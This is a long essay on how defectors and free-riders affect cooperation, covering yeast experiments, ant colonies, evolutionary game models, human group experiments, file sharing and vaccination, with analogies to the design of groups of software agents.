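The coexistence result came from a 2009 experiment in which Gore and his colleagues let producers compete with a strain they had engineered to make no invertase. Allen and Nowak (2013) report in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* that the two converged on a lasting mix in most cases, which they describe as consistent with a snowdrift game. Under the standard snowdrift payoffs, a lasting mix is worse for the group than full cooperation, so coexistence is not evidence that the defectors are useful.

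Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured how the defectors affected the group. They grew yeast in small shaken wells of sucrose. Each day they moved one part in 667 of every culture to a fresh well, so a population had to multiply 667-fold in a day to maintain its size. The strains carried different fluorescent colours, so the researchers could count each one.

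The mixed populations went through cycles. Dense cultures had plenty of free glucose, so non-producers, which spend no resources making the enzyme, grew faster. As producers became scarcer, glucose did too, and the population shrank. At low density, the little glucose that producers keep for themselves mattered more, so their share rose again. The cycles narrowed towards a stable mix with only about 9% producers.

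At that mix the population had 57,800 cells per microlitre, 3% fewer than the 59,600 for producers alone, a difference within the measurement error. Sanchez told Technology Networks, in *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*, that without the coloured labels the researchers couldn't have known that 90% of the cells were taking advantage of the others.

The difference appeared only when conditions got worse. Once the populations had stabilized, Sanchez and Gore diluted them more heavily, either for one day or permanently.

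| Change in daily dilution | Producers only | Stable mix |
|---|---|---|
| From 667-fold to 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same increase in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A rough calculation from their figures shows why the one-day shock was so destructive. After a 32,000-fold dilution, a 200-microlitre well of either kind of population would restart with about 370 cells. All of these make invertase in a population of producers, but only about 30 do in a mixed one. Yeast grow quickly on sucrose only once there are enough producers to build up a pool of glucose. With too few producers, the cells grow too slowly to make up for the next day's dilution, and the population dies out even as the share of producers rises.

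Sanchez and Gore repeated the shock at ten strengths and found that the mixed populations were about five times less resilient. The mixed populations survived the gradual change, presumably because selection had time to raise the number of producers during the intermediate step.

These results are consistent with those of MacLean and colleagues, whose model predicts no advantage for a mix in well-shaken cultures. The strains also differed. Lindsay and colleagues point out that non-producers from the laboratory lineage that Sanchez and Gore used grow poorly on sucrose alone, whereas the non-producers on MacLean's plates could feed themselves fairly well. A population whose defectors can feed themselves might cope better when producers are few. But MacLean and colleagues measured one round of growth and applied no shock, so nobody knows whether their more productive mixes were also more fragile.

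The defectors' indirect effect in this yeast was therefore harmful. This harm did not show in the total in normal times, because a population with 9% producers could supply nearly everything it needed, though with very little to spare.

### When the producers change too

In the experiments described so far, the strategies were fixed and only their shares could change. Gudelj's group later let the producers evolve. Lindsay and colleagues engineered a stronger non-producer that can live on sucrose by itself. In shaken cultures it outgrew producers within a day at every starting share, so theory predicted that producers would die out.

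Three mixed cultures started with about 10% producers and grew for ten daily rounds, or roughly 100 generations. The share of producers fell to about 6% and then held steady. The producers had evolved to make more invertase. This was surprising because extra enzyme takes more resources to make and gives free-riders more to eat, and in most earlier experiments microbes under this kind of pressure had cut production.

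Lindsay and colleagues engineered strains with one change at a time and found two reasons for the overproducers' advantage. First, more invertase releases more glucose into the water, which makes non-producers grow fast and wastefully. Producers already grow wastefully because they take up some sugar before it spreads, so they lose less efficiency than non-producers. Second, the extra glucose makes producers build more sugar transporters, so they take up a larger share of the sugar they release. The overproducers lost their advantage in very dilute sucrose, where the trade-off between speed and efficiency is weak or absent.

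In the standard models, self-interest leads to too few contributions, but here selection favoured larger ones, partly because they hurt the cells that didn't contribute. The producers that Lindsay and colleagues evolved without any non-producers also raised their output, so free-riding wasn't necessary for this increase. Overproducers also increase relative to ordinary producers.

Whether tolerating defectors makes the population better off depends on whether the measure is growth rate or the number of cells grown from a given amount of sugar. Cultures with more producers grew faster, and engineered overproducers sped them up further. But when producers were common enough, cultures ended up with fewer cells from the same sugar, and overproducers made this loss much worse. The model of MacLean and colleagues, for cells growing on plates, had favoured a mix of producers and defectors on both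 measures.

Cells can also escape free-riders by no longer sharing. Lindsay, Pawlowska and Gudelj (2019), in *Privatization of public goods can cause population decline*, added a third type of yeast to a stable community of producers and cheats. The new type took in sucrose whole and digested it inside the cell, which left nothing for cheats to exploit. It replaced both the producers and the cheats, but the community became less able to survive. The new type grew more slowly than the producers, and slow growth can lead to decline when a population regularly shrinks to a few cells and has to regrow.

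### Cells that take turns at the work

Microbes that don't cooperate can belong to the same strain as those that do. The bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium provokes inflammation in its host's gut, which helps it outcompete the bacteria that normally live there. Any *Salmonella* cell can benefit from the inflammation without helping to cause it, so mutants that contribute nothing can spread. *Stabilization of cooperative virulence by the expression of an avirulent phenotype* (Diard, Garcia and colleagues, 2013) examines how this cooperation persists despite such mutants.

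At any time, some of the cells are virulent and others aren't, although all are genetically identical. Eawag (2013), a Swiss research institute, compares the virulent cells to worker ants, which build the nest but don't reproduce, and the others to the queen, which reproduces but doesn't build. The non-virulent cells pass on the same genes that make their neighbours virulent. They also help to stabilise virulence, because a mutant that is never virulent has less of an advantage over a clone in which many cells already grow without being virulent.

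The idle cells are part of a division of labour within the clone. Removing them would take away most of the clone's growth and leave it more exposed to real defectors. MacLean's non-producers, by contrast, were a separate lineage, and any benefit they brought was a side effect of their own growth.

### Cheating ants and idle ants

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queen. Its workers all lay eggs, which develop into clones of themselves, and share the colony's work. Some colonies also contain a separate lineage of cheaters, which lay more eggs and do very little work. In laboratory experiments reported in *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013), the cheaters survived and reproduced better than the workers they lived with, but a group made up only of cheaters produced no offspring.

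The lineage has nevertheless lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations, according to genetic estimates. It lowers the fitness of its nestmates, so its long survival doesn't mean that it benefits the colonies.

In most other social insects, too, around half of the workers are idle at any moment. In *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2016) argue that the idle workers are a reserve. In their simulation, 75 workers wander over a grid and tire after each task. In one type of colony, all workers respond equally readily to a task. In the other, some respond only when the task is urgent, so they are often idle.

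Colonies with idle workers always completed fewer tasks, but they lasted longer over a range of workloads because some ants were still fresh when the busy ones were exhausted. This advantage disappeared if workers recovered immediately. The result also depends a good deal on a strict rule that a colony dies the first time a step passes without anyone completing a task. Hasegawa and colleagues defend the rule by citing jobs such as cleaning eggs. In termites, if this cleaning stops even briefly, infections kill the eggs.

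They also watched eight real colonies of *Myrmica kotokui*. In all eight, the least active tenth of workers tended to do more when the most active tenth were doing less. The correlation was weak, averaging −0.13. In an earlier experiment with such ants, the idle workers took up the colony's tasks once the researchers had removed all the active ones. This is the clearest contrast with *Pristomyrmex*, whose cheaters couldn't raise a single offspring when left to themselves.

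Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs 'lazy' workers*, tested the idea by removing ants from 20 colonies of another species, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, whose workers spent about 60% of their time immobile. When they removed the most active fifth, the colony was as active as before within a week, and some previously idle ants had started to work. When they removed the least active fifth, idleness fell and was still low two weeks later.

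So the idle ants act as a reserve, but the colony doesn't seem to keep that reserve at a particular size, at least over two weeks. Charbonneau and colleagues conclude that any function these ants have is less urgent than foraging or caring for the brood. The colonies may have more idle workers than they need.

Idleness may serve no purpose. Khajehnejad, García and Meyer (2023), in *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles*, derive it from a simple game in which individuals adjust their activity to their surroundings and to each other. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* attributes much of it to chance differences between workers that the colony can't control. Idle ants could still be useful in an emergency under either account, but we can't infer that colonies need so many just because idle ants are common.

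### From organisms to designed agents

The yeast experiments show that a real population can do better with defectors in it, for reasons that weren't built into a model. They don't show how often this happens. The effect disappeared when the sugar was very dilute and when the flask was well shaken, and laboratory conditions may have helped create it. MacLean and colleagues acknowledge that making invertase after the sucrose has gone might be sensible in the wild, where more sucrose could arrive at any moment.

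They expect the causes to be common elsewhere, since people also waste less food in a famine, and few organisms know exactly how much of a shared good the group needs. Groups of software agents could easily have the same faults. If the assistants sharing a search index clean it on a fixed schedule, whether or not it is dirty, some of that work is useless, and the group would gain if a few assistants stopped doing it.

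But it would also gain if the assistants could see when the index was clean. In the yeast model, a population of producers did best once it had accurate information about the sucrose, even though the other sources of waste remained. Unlike yeast, software can often be given such information. A designer who finds that a system works better with some defectors should therefore first check whether the cooperators lack information they need. If they do, the defectors are making up for a fault that might be easier to fix.

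The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to a system of designed agents. Producers made up 9% of the yeast in Sanchez and Gore's wells because of how fast the two strains divided at a given dilution. A designer can set how many agents do a job, unless the agents' users are free to copy whichever set-up earns more, which would bring back something like selection. Cell counts are a reasonable measure of welfare for yeast but are too crude for agents that work for different people.

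The engineered yeast also differ from software in that a cell without the gene for invertase can't start making it when producers run short. An idle agent may be able to step in, as the *Myrmica* workers did, or it may be as useless alone as the *Pristomyrmex* cheaters, and its ordinary behaviour doesn't show which. The ant researchers found out by removing the active workers, and Sanchez and Gore by imposing a shock that was new to the population. A designer can run both tests on copies of a system before deciding that its idle agents are harmless.

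## Evolutionary models in which defectors keep cooperation stable

Defectors made Sanchez and Gore's yeast less able to survive a shock, but in some evolutionary models they have the opposite effect, because their presence preserves the defences that limit defection.

Suppose that the 100 assistants also swap search results in pairs, and that each uses a little computing time to run a check for partners that take results without giving any, so that it can avoid them. The check is worth running as long as some assistants take without giving. Once all of them give, an assistant without the check does slightly better than one with it. If users copy the set-ups that do better, the check gradually disappears, leaving no assistant able to avoid the next defector.

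A defence against defectors can disappear even if it doesn't lower the payoff of the players who have it. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) deals with repeated games between players who remember only the previous round. Such a player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. If two players always cooperate after mutual cooperation, they never stop once they have both cooperated, so the other three probabilities don't affect their payoffs. These include the response to a partner's defection, so mutations can turn a player that retaliates into one that forgives everything, and its payoff doesn't fall until a defector arrives.

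In *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, McNamara and Leimar (2010) argue that even small differences between individuals can stabilise cooperation by "maintaining the need to deal with cheaters".

### Choosy hosts and cheating symbionts

*Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) presents the clearest model of this effect. It describes a host species and its symbionts, such as legumes and the root bacteria that supply them with nitrogen in return for food. Each host carries many unrelated strains of symbiont.

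A host inherits two traits: how much it gives its symbionts (a, from 0 to 1) and how strongly it favours the more generous ones (c, from 0 to 3). A symbiont inherits only its own generosity (b, from 0 to 1). The host's fitness is

(1 − a) + xya·b̄ − gc.

The first term is what the host keeps for itself. The second is its return on what it gives, which rises with b̄, the average generosity of the symbionts it supports. The last is what the host loses by being choosy. In the main simulations, x and y, the value of help to each species, are both 5, and g is 0.1.

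A symbiont gives b to its host and keeps 1 − b for itself, and the help it gets from the host is proportional to e^(bc), where c is the host's choosiness. If half of the symbionts are fully generous and half give nothing, a host with c = 1 directs 73% of its help to the generous half. If all the symbionts are equally generous, they all get the same help however choosy the host is, so the host bears the burden of choosing without any benefit. Choosiness also harms the symbionts as a whole, by about 10% at c = 1.

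Foster and Kokko started with symbionts that varied in generosity and ran the model for 2,000 generations. At first choosy hosts did better, so choosiness spread, and generous symbionts spread with it. That removed the variation that had made choosing worthwhile. Hosts that didn't choose then took over, so stingy symbionts got as much help as generous ones. Cooperation collapsed among the symbionts and then among the hosts. Choosing never reduced the hosts' fitness by more than 5% on average, and the reduction was less than 2% when the symbionts stopped cooperating.

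The outcome changed when a few less generous symbionts entered the population in every generation.

| Supply of less generous symbionts per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Immigrants, 1 in 100,000 | Cooperation evolves, then collapses |
| Immigrants, 1 in 10,000 | Cooperation rises and falls in cycles |
| Immigrants, 1 in 100 | Cooperation is stable |
| Mutation, with 10% dropping one step in generosity | Cooperation is stable |

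In this model, cheats raise welfare only compared with a collapse of cooperation. Under the fitness formulas, each species scores 25 if everyone gives fully and no host is choosy, and 1 after cooperation collapses. The best mix therefore contains no cheats, but it doesn't last. A small, steady inflow of cheats keeps fitness somewhat below 25 but prevents it from falling to 1.

Some evidence from nature supports the model. Legumes punish bacteria that supply too little nitrogen, and bacteria that supply none persist alongside them. But the same pattern would appear if the punishment were imperfect. Foster and Kokko also mention ants that farm fungus. A specialist parasite overruns their gardens if the ants tend them badly. Little and Currie (2009), in *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, studied this parasite in small experimental ant colonies. The parasite is an outside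 threat and not a defector, since it was never a partner in the exchange. A defence against defectors may therefore survive because it is useful against something else.

The argument also assumes that partners can gain by cheating. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* criticises several prominent models of trade between species for building in the threat of cheating by assuming that giving always reduces the giver's fitness. Foster and Kokko's model also assumes this for symbionts. If neither partner could gain by giving less, the hosts would need no defence and the population would need no cheats.

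### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

In the host model, immigration or mutation supplies the cheats. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, considered another source of defectors, individuals who are unable to help because they are sick, for example. Selection can't remove them, since healthy parents may have sick offspring. Individuals who help only partners with a good record avoid wasting help on these defectors, which gives them an advantage over those who help everyone. They would lose this advantage if everyone were able to help.

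Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, examined how large the supply of defectors has to be. In their simulations, the same players meet repeatedly, and each can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The simplest version that shows the effect has three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives one defection in ten. Players usually change strategy by payoff-based imitation, but occasionally pick one at random, at a frequency called the mutation rate.

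When mutations are rare, the population cycles between strategies. Generous players sometimes replace defectors. Once no defectors are left, generous players earn the same as unconditional cooperators, so chance alone can make unconditional cooperators common. A single defector can then take over. Large populations spend nearly all their time in the defecting part of the cycle.

More frequent mutation stops the drift. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 a round to a defector, while a generous player loses only 0.07, so generous players do better when even a few defectors are present. In a population of 100, mutation rates from about 2.5% to 6% gave a cooperation rate of around 90%. Below 0.4%, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. Mutation that is too frequent also undermines cooperation, because random choices then fill the population with players that defectors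 can exploit.

The best rates were 1–3% when players could use any strategy based on their partner's last move, and 3–5% when they also remembered their own last move.

More cooperation means higher welfare in this game, since every act of cooperation adds b − c to the total. Full cooperation would raise welfare further, and the random defectors are part of the reason the population falls short of it. Defectors also explain only part of the improvement, because mutation introduces generous players into populations of defectors often enough for them to start spreading.

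*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar cycle in which the defence has a drawback. Its conditional cooperators cooperate with unconditional cooperators and defect against defectors, but they occasionally withhold cooperation from each other. They therefore decline when there are no defectors, which leaves the population vulnerable to a burst of them. The conditional cooperators recover only after defectors have become common again, so defectors do restore the defence, but they do a good deal of harm first.

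Variation can also help in models without defences. Tkadlec and colleagues describe an earlier model of a game with a fixed maximum number of rounds, which ends as soon as either player defects. If everyone plans to defect in round ten, the best plan is to defect in round nine, and the same reasoning leads back to defecting in round one. When mutations are common, some partners cooperate for much longer than average, and a player does better by continuing to cooperate in case it has met one of them. Players then cooperate for more rounds, and welfare rises because each of those rounds benefits both of them. This result does not support tolerating defectors, because the unusually cooperative players are the ones who make it worthwhile to keep cooperating.

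### Populations that a few defectors ruin

Whether a population benefits from unavoidable defectors depends on how it sustains cooperation. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models strangers who are randomly matched to play a prisoner's dilemma after each sees a few of the other's past actions. Most players choose whatever gives them the highest long-run payoff, but a small fraction stick to a fixed behaviour regardless of payoff.

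These committed players make several arrangements that economists proposed for sustaining cooperation among strangers fail. In one, a player who meets a defector starts defecting too, which spreads defection to others. The threat of this spread deters everyone as long as nobody defects, but players who defect regardless set it off.

When players see only their partner's own past actions, cooperation can survive if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In that case, if players see at least two past actions, essentially only one rule works. Players cooperate with a partner who has no recorded defections, defect against one who has two or more, and sometimes defect against one who has a single defection. If defecting gains more against a cooperator, everyone ends up defecting. The game that Tkadlec and colleagues use is exactly on the border between these two cases,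 because a defector saves the same cost c against either kind of partner.

Some populations have no defence against defection that defectors could help maintain. In *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (2025), agents on a grid interact only with their neighbours and can cooperate, defect or solve their problem alone. Cooperators do well by clustering together. For some payoffs, the population could reach full cooperation without mutation, but a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough to undo it. Defectors got into the clusters and broke them up, and agents who worked alone took over.

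### Defectors that clear the way

Defectors can also restore cooperation by displacing other defectors. *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) adds "jokers" to a public goods game. Jokers neither contribute nor take anything, so they are defectors but not free-riders, and they also damage the shared good.

In their main example, agents play in groups of five. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 3 units, which cooperators and defectors share equally. Each joker destroys 0.4 units, a loss that the cooperators and defectors also share. Jokers always end up with 0.

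Defectors do better than cooperators, as in any public goods game, and replace them. Once nobody contributes, defectors share only the damage, so jokers, who get 0, do better. A lone cooperator among four jokers contributes 1 unit, produces 3 and loses 1.6 to damage, which leaves it with 0.4. This is more than the jokers get, so cooperators replace them, and defectors can then invade again.

The cycle requires jokers to do moderate damage. If each joker destroyed more than 0.5 units, the lone cooperator would lose by contributing and jokers would take over permanently. If jokers did no damage, cooperators would die out. The cycle also depends on the mutation rate, which is how often agents switch type at random. At low rates the population settles into a regular cycle, but above about 1% it settles into a steady mix.

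Jokers thus produce more cooperation than the game has without them, but only in short bursts. Arenas and colleagues report the shares of the three types but not the average payoff, so it isn't clear how much welfare the population gains over a cycle. Full cooperation would give every agent a payoff of 2 all the time. Jokers get their advantage from being immune to the damage they do, but real saboteurs might not be immune if they need the shared resource themselves.

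*Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) reports a longer chain of invasions on a lattice. Agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma using one of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and extortion. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned a high enough payoff and otherwise switches. Extortion ensures that whenever its partner gains, it gains more.

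When the temptation to defect is small, win-stay-lose-shift takes over the whole lattice. When the temptation rises above a certain level, defectors invade. Extortioners and tit-for-tat players surrounded by defectors do as well as the defectors, so they spread among them by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then survive beside the extortioners, because they earn a small positive payoff against extortioners but nothing or a loss against defectors. All five strategies end up coexisting.

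Whether all five strategies coexist depends on how agents revise their strategies and on the network. Szolnoki and Perc let an agent consider any of the five and favour it if it would earn more against the current neighbours. Under this rule, all five coexist even when the temptation to defect is small, provided a few agents have very many connections. When agents could only imitate a neighbour, unconditional cooperators and extortioners always died out.

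In this model, defectors make room for unconditional cooperators but probably reduce cooperation overall. Two win-stay-lose-shift players settle into cooperating with each other, so the population was already cooperating fully before defectors broke it up. Szolnoki and Perc report how common each strategy is, which doesn't show that welfare is higher.

In a newer model, cooperators benefit because defectors move more than they do. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 linked sites, each with its own small population playing a public goods game. Without movement, the density at each site settles at 0.020 for cooperators and 0.102 for defectors. When both types can move and defectors spread 100 times as fast as cooperators, cooperators come to outnumber defectors at about 35% of the sites. Average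 densities rise to 0.102 for cooperators and 0.167 for defectors.

The total population more than doubles from a starting population of mostly defectors, which is a gain if population size measures welfare, as it did for the yeast. But by the model's equations, an established population of only cooperators would level off at a density of about 0.675, two and a half times the density of the mobile mixed population.

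### Defences without live defectors

In the models of choosy hosts and generous players, defectors are useful because the defence would disappear without them, but a designer may be able to preserve it in some other way. Tkadlec and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing unconditional cooperators, one of their three strategies, with a second copy of "always defect". Generous players then had no harmless strategy to drift into, so cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate and no longer depended on defectors being frequent.

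Foster and Kokko found that a steady influx of very choosy hosts would also stabilise cooperation, but they set this aside because they could think of no biological reason for such an influx. With software, the influx can come from an operator reinstalling the check whenever it updates the assistants.

*Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock, 1994) describes a simulation with a defence of this kind built in. Thirty players choose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player keeps an estimate of every other player's value as a partner, starting at 3. After each game the estimate moves 30% of the way towards the latest payoff, and players refuse any partner whose estimate is below 1.6. Against an unconditional defector, a cooperator's estimate falls to 2.1 and then to 1.47, so it refuses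 a third game. Evolution can change the players' strategies but not the refusal rule, so even unconditional cooperators can survive an invasion by unconditional defectors.

A fixed refusal rule can miss players who defect only occasionally. Under these settings, a player could defect against an unconditional cooperator in every third game without the cooperator's estimate ever falling below 1.63. The cooperator would keep accepting games, and the defector would average 3.67 per game, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Retaliation would stop this, but the tendency to retaliate can evolve away in a fully cooperative population, where players never use it. The population then loses its protection against occasional defection, even though the refusal rule still works as designed.

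Simulated defectors could keep the evolving part of the defence in use. The operator of the shared index could send in test assistants that take search results and give none, or that give just often enough to escape the check. Tkadlec and colleagues found that variation in behaviour promotes cooperation even when nobody inherits or copies it, so ordinary assistants that occasionally defect on instruction might be enough. Because they would be following instructions, they wouldn't be breaking the rules, and they could return whatever they took. Users might copy a real defector for its earnings, but they would have no such reason to copy these assistants.

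The tests will work only if failing them puts an assistant at a disadvantage. In these models, defectors preserve defences because players without a defence earn less and others stop copying them. If an operator only logs the failures, assistants without the check will still earn slightly more and will still spread. The tests also have to be frequent enough, just as Foster and Kokko's model needed a large enough supply of cheats, though the threshold for real agents could be quite different.

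Simulated defectors have an advantage over a fixed rule where users control their own assistants. A user can remove a check that the operator installed, but would then lose out whenever the assistant met a simulated defector. The main weakness of simulated defectors is that they use only the tactics their designer thought of. Agents might also learn to recognise them, and then keep a defence that works only in tests. Live defectors have neither weakness, though an operator could reduce both by copying the behaviour of real defectors it had caught.

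## Human groups that work with free-riders in them

Free-riders could help a human group in a simpler way than by maintaining its defences. If a few people's work is enough for everyone, the others save the effort of repeating it. Information is the clearest example, since one person can find something out and the rest can copy it.

### Rogers's paradox

Suppose two shops sell the same goods, but one is cheaper. Each night there is a 10% chance that the other shop becomes the cheaper one. Shoppers gain 1 by going to the cheaper shop. Searchers check both shops every morning and always choose correctly, but lose 0.2 by checking. Copiers go wherever a randomly chosen shopper went the day before. The searchers are the cooperators, because their choices inform everyone else's.

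| Share who search | A searcher earns | A copier earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 (a lone copier) | 0.80 |
| 63% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 37.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The best mix has 37% copiers. But copying still yields a higher payoff than searching, so copiers spread until they make up 62.5% of the population. Everyone's payoff is then 0.80, the same as if nobody could copy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of this kind in 1988, and the result is known as Rogers's paradox.

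The tie has the same cause as the one in the volunteer's dilemma, since a searcher earns 0.80 whatever the others do. Copiers give up no payoff to search, but they lose just as much by following out-of-date choices.

Kameda and Nakanishi (2003), in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, argue that real groups avoid the paradox because people are more flexible than Rogers's searchers, who ignore everyone else. A person whose own evidence is weak can copy what others are doing. Copying then makes searchers more accurate and also saves copiers money.

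In a simulation of this, the world changes in 1% of generations. Each agent sees what three members of the previous generation chose, and can give up some of its payoff to get a clue that is right 66% of the time. Evolution sets whether agents get the clue, how strong it must be before they act on it, and how closely they follow the majority. When getting the clue took away 5.4% of the benefit of a right choice, fewer than 5% of agents got it. The population still did better on average than one that couldn't copy, in which every agent got the clue.

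This supports letting agents copy, but not necessarily having free-riders. Kameda and Nakanishi don't report how a population would do if everyone bought the clue and also watched the others. Everyone in that population would probably earn more than the searchers in the mixed one, because the choices they saw would be based on more recent evidence. If so, the stable mix would do worse than universal searching. Flexible searchers avoid the tie in Rogers's model, but they also lose more when others stop searching.

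### Guessing where the rabbit is

Kameda and Nakanishi also ran an experiment with 300 students at Hokkaido University. In each of 60 rounds, a student guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in, and earned 30 yen for a correct guess. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. Students could get a clue that was right 67% of the time. It cost 15 yen in some sessions and was free in others. Some students worked alone, while others worked in groups of six and saw what three other members had guessed in the previous round.

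| | Clue costs 15 yen | Clue is free |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of six | 877.5 yen (36.4 correct) | 1,263.8 yen (42.1 correct) |
| Working alone | 841.4 yen (37.2 correct) | 1,210.7 yen (40.4 correct) |

Judging from their earnings, group members bought a clue in about 14 of the 60 rounds when clues cost money, and students working alone bought one in about 18. The share of searchers in the groups fell over time, and the groups became more alike. Members also tended to specialise in searching or copying. Kameda and Nakanishi take this as evidence that the groups were approaching a stable mix of the two.

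The group members earned 36 yen more than the students who worked alone, mainly because they spent less on clues. But working alone is the wrong baseline for judging the effect of free-riders, because it removes all copying. The groups' advantage was larger, at 53 yen, when clues were free and nobody had a reason to free-ride.

A better baseline is a group in which everyone searches in every round and can see the others' guesses. The groups with free clues did this and got 42.1 rounds right. If they had paid 15 yen for each clue, they would have been left with less than 400 yen each, which is less than half of what the groups with free-riders earned.

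The apparently large gain from free-riding arose because the clue was too expensive. Students who never bought one and guessed at random could expect 30 correct answers and 900 yen, which is more than the mixed groups earned. Each member of a mixed group spent about 215 yen on clues, but the group's extra correct answers were worth only about 192 yen to each member, so if anything, even these groups bought too many clues.

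### Choosing where to hunt

Members made their own guesses in the rabbit experiment, but in *Democracy under uncertainty*, Kameda, Tsukasaki and colleagues (2010) studied groups that had to make one decision together. They put 180 students into groups of six, and each group chose which of ten imaginary hunting grounds to visit. All six members shared the catch equally, whether or not they had helped to choose.

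The experiment had 24 trials of three hunts each. Before every trial, each member decided whether to pay 3 yen to see clues about the hunting grounds and whether to pay another 3 yen to vote. In half the groups, the ground with the most votes won. In the others, the computer followed whichever voter had been most accurate during practice.

Kameda and colleagues expected a stable mix of contributors and free-riders because each additional informed voter improves the decision by less than the one before. They first simulated groups of 12 agents in which more successful strategies spread. Agents that searched and voted coexisted with agents that did neither, while agents that did only one died out. Under majority voting, 45% of agents contributed at the lowest reported cost, and 27% when the cost was five times higher.

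The students behaved similarly. By the last eight trials, almost nobody voted without having seen the clues. This made free-riders easier to tolerate, because they left the decision to people who had information instead of making it worse by voting at random.

The students contributed more than self-interest predicts. In the majority-rule groups, an average of 3.13 members were still searching and voting on the last trial. In the curve that Kameda and colleagues fitted to the earnings, each member's share before costs is 60 − 9/N yen when N members contribute.

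| Contributors | Each member's share before costs | Group total after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 300 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 321 |
| 3 | 57 | 324 |
| 4 | 57.75 | 322.5 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 315 |

A second contributor adds 4.5 yen to everyone's share but pays 6 yen, so self-interested members would stop at one contributor, though the group as a whole does best with three. On this curve, the students settled at almost exactly the best mix and earned 3% more than they would have with all six contributing.

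The raw averages differ from the curve. They have a small peak at three contributors, but the highest group total came when all six members contributed. The curve could not show both because its formula allows only one peak. The raw averages are not decisive either. Members chose whether to contribute, so groups with six contributors may have differed from the others in some other way. An experiment that assigned the number of contributors would give a clearer answer. These groups worked well with free-riders, but we don't know whether the free-riders improved their results.

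Free-riding also made earnings less equal. With three contributors, a free-rider earned 57 yen per trial and a contributor earned 51. In the last eight trials, 32% of the students in the majority-rule groups either contributed every time or never did. Kameda and colleagues suggest that members who could talk beforehand might take turns, which would spread the cost without changing the number of contributors.

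### File sharing

Outside the laboratory, some groups have kept going with far more free-riders. Gnutella was a file-sharing network in which users' computers passed searches to each other and sent files directly, without a central server. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) recorded its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches.

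Adar and Huberman counted defectors, but they couldn't tell how many of them were also free-riders, because Gnutella hid who was downloading. They could see what each user offered, but this overstated some contributions, since many of the computers that shared files never answered a search.

Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *The Virtual Commons*, used a mathematical model to argue that file-sharing networks can work well despite a great deal of free-riding. They disagreed with an earlier warning that one such network might collapse.

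How many free-riders a file-sharing network can support depends on how much its users download. Suppose that 100 users each download 10 files a day and each sharer can send 50. Twenty sharers can meet the demand, so if they have all the files that people want, the other 80 users can share nothing without slowing anyone down. If each user downloads 30 files a day, meeting the demand takes 60 sharers. With only 20, two-thirds of the requests have to wait or fail.

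Adar and Huberman describe two ways free-riders can add to the load on Gnutella. Computers that share files accept only a limited number of connections, so the few popular ones fill up. Searches also travel only a limited number of steps, so as more computers join, some of those with files end up out of reach. Free-riders contribute by passing on other people's searches, but Adar and Huberman expect this to help less as the number of free-riders grows.

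In a later version of their paper, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2008) concluded that the best outcome for the network sometimes includes free-riding, because sharing takes resources and adds little when a file is already easy to get. But they also found that without outside incentives, there would be more free-riding than is best. Giving better service to users who share could correct this.

*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures from 2000 and reported that Gnutella's performance was getting worse. Other file-sharing communities adopted rules to deal with free-riders. *Institutional solutions to free-riding in peer-to-peer networks* describes the rules used by groups sharing pirated files.

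The survival of file sharing is therefore weak evidence that tolerating free-riders makes a group better off. The traffic records show that a network could run for a time while most users shared nothing. They can't show how well it would have run with more sharers, or whether the extra files and speed would have been worth the sharers' trouble.

### Vaccination

Epidemiologists can calculate how many people can forgo vaccination without letting a disease keep spreading. They use R₀ for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R₀(1 − v) others on average. The disease can't keep spreading once this number is 1 or less, which happens when v reaches 1 − 1/R₀.

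If R₀ is 4 and the vaccine works perfectly, the herd immunity threshold is 75%. The other quarter of the population can free-ride by going unvaccinated, without keeping the disease in circulation.

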